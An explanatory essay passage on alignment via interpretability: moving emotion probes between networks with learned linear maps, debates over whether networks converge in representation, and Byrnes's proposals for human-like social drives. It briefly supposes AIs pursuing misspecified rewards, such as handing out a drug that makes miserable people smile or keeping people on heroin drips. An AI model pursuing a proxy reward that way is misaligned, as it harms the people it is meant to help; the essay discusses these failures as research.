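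The monitoring probes work more like innate circuitry. They stay connected after training, and when one flags a claim, the system interrupts the model and makes it reconsider. Byrnes's social attention reflex would interrupt a person's thoughts in a similar way. Much of the 58 percent reduction came from these interruptions, so a readout that stays connected may change behaviour more than one used only to compute rewards.

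### Moving a probe to another network

Suppose a second network learns the two features from the earlier example but represents them rotated by about 53 degrees. Activity (a, b) in the first network corresponds to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) in the second. Each feature is spread across both units in the second network.

| Text | First network | Second network | Old probe | Repaired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
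| Tearful message | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Letter about a death | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | −0.2 | 1 |
| Tax form | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Message about lunch | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The old probe, with weights (1, 0), now gives the letter about a death a lower distress reading than the message about lunch. To repair it, an engineer can run both networks on the tearful message and the tax form, and find the linear map M that turns the second network's activity into the first's. These two pairs determine the map:

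M(a, b) = (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b)

M correctly maps the letter to (1, 1), even though the engineer did not use the letter to find M. The engineer can then apply the old probe to the mapped activity, which is the same as using new weights of (0.6, 0.8) directly on the second network. Both networks had to process the same texts, but no one had to label the second network's texts for distress.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that probes and steering transfer between networks by different rules, because a probe measures activity whereas steering adds to it. If the second network represented distress with numbers twice as large, an engineer would have to halve the probe's weight but double the amount added in steering. If the second network's representation were only a rotated version of the first's, both rules would give the same result.

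### How similar different networks are

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared way of representing the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), their main evidence came from comparing each item's nearest neighbours in two networks. They listed the k items that each network represented as most similar to it, then calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. If six of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks, its overlap would be 0.6.

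The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from translating between networks that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, called an embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns to translate embeddings without seeing any text processed by both networks. The method maps each network's embeddings into a shared space and back. It adjusts the maps until translated embeddings resemble the target network's own, translating an embedding there and back gives nearly the original, and texts keep their similarities to each other.

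They tested this by translating a text's embedding and finding the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other network. For pairs of networks built on different underlying models, the closest match came from the same text between 82 and 100 percent of the time. Without translation, it almost never did. Three of the networks were built on the same older model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so a common origin can make two networks compatible without a learned map.

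Translation was less reliable on unfamiliar material. The team trained the maps on questions and Wikipedia passages, and they still worked well on tweets for most pairs. But on medical records, the maps found the right match only 1 percent of the time for one pair and less than 15 percent of the time for several others. A map that works in everyday conversation could therefore fail on unusual kinds of distress, where a mistaken reward might matter most.

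Steering directions can also transfer. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, learned a map from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion. They took a direction that made the smaller model write about dogs and mapped it into the larger model, where it had the same effect. The two models belong to the same family and split text into pieces the same way, so this is a fairly easy case. Jha's networks were more varied, but all of them were transformers. Neither experiment shows that a probe could move between a transformer and a very different kind of learner.

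In 2026 several teams questioned how much networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some widely used similarity measures rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more numbers that can match by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 pairs, and researchers often report only the best match.

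To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items went together and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues then found that the match extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each network using links with the shortest possible total length, and found that more capable networks had more of these links in common. The match was weaker when the links also had to be similar in length.

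This only partly helps probes, because a weighted sum depends on distances as well as on which items are neighbours. Two networks could both place a tearful message near a letter about a death, and converting one network's representations into the other's could still require a complicated map.

A flexible map can also make networks look more similar than they are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that if a network has at least as many units as there are test items, a linear map can usually match it to any other such network on those items. In the two-unit example, a linear map can fit almost any two pairs of points exactly, so fitting the tearful message and the tax form was no evidence that the networks were similar. The evidence came from the letter, which the engineer had left out of the fit.

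### The same concepts with different motives

Even a perfect map between two networks' representations would not show that the networks have the same goals. Both could predict the same distress while only one chose actions to reduce it. Similarly, some people with psychopathy may recognise distress without being moved by it.

The emotion studies support this distinction. The Gemma model trained only to predict text, not to help or comfort anyone, had much the same arrangement of emotions as Claude. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) argues that if the arrangement is stable across models, language modelling itself probably tends to produce it.

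To compare motives more directly, researchers could map Claude's "hostile" direction into another model, steer with it, and see whether it lowers the scores of the same activities by similar amounts. Bello's experiment made two models write about dogs, which shows that a topic transferred but not that a preference did.

### Byrnes's options and the updating dilemma

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers how to give human-like social drives to a hypothetical AI that learns as the cortex does. He writes that the system would need concepts of human emotions, with labels that its reward function could use, and he lists three ways to get them.

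In the first option, the AI has human-like emotions of its own and learns concepts for them, and its reward function finds those concepts the way Byrnes proposes for the brain. In the second, the AI learns about emotions by watching people, perhaps on YouTube, and programmers then find the concepts inside it and label them. In the third, programmers build the concepts by hand. Byrnes suspects that the third option doesn't make sense, because most of the work is connecting an emotion to sights, sounds and situations, and the AI would have to learn those connections.

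Byrnes leans towards the second option, which is closest to the work on probes, but he isn't sure. All three would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions, which nobody has. Labeling the concepts would be only the first step, because the AI would still have to use them when thinking about people, and the reward function would have to respond. He also warns against rewarding only other people's pleasure, because a very powerful AI might then keep everyone on heroin drips.

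The second option raises what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system keeps labelling situations as good or bad, and the AI's motivations depend on a readout trained on those labels. If the readout keeps learning, it will follow the labels even where they no longer mean what the designers intended. For example, labels based on facial expressions might be accurate until someone invents a drug that makes miserable people smile. The readout would then learn to classify those people as happy, and the AI would have a reason to hand out the drug.

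If the readout stops learning, it can become inaccurate as the AI's concepts change. Suppose the first network in the earlier example kept learning and its features rotated by 30 degrees a month. The frozen probe's reading for the tearful message would fall from 1 to 0.87, then 0.5, then zero. Goodfire largely avoided this problem because its reward probes read a frozen model and training lasted only 360 steps. A frozen copy could still evaluate what a brain-like AI wrote, but it couldn't detect new ideas that the AI developed over years of learning.

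Both possibilities seemed unacceptable to Byrnes, and he kept rejecting plans because of one or the other. He now tentatively prefers to let the readout keep learning, partly because people already live with that risk. He would also have the AI start by thinking about the dangers of advanced AI and discussing them with people, which would delay some of the new technologies that could make the labels misleading. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it already had, but he also thinks philosophical reasoning could substantially change its concepts even if it never built anything.

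A frozen readout might last longer if engineers regularly ran the old and new versions of the AI on the same texts and refit a learned map between their internal representations. This would correct a simple rotation, but it would not help if the concept itself had changed. For example, the AI might come to distinguish grief that a mourner wants to feel from distress that the mourner wants to end. Engineers could not tell from the old labels for "distress" which of the two the AI should try to relieve.
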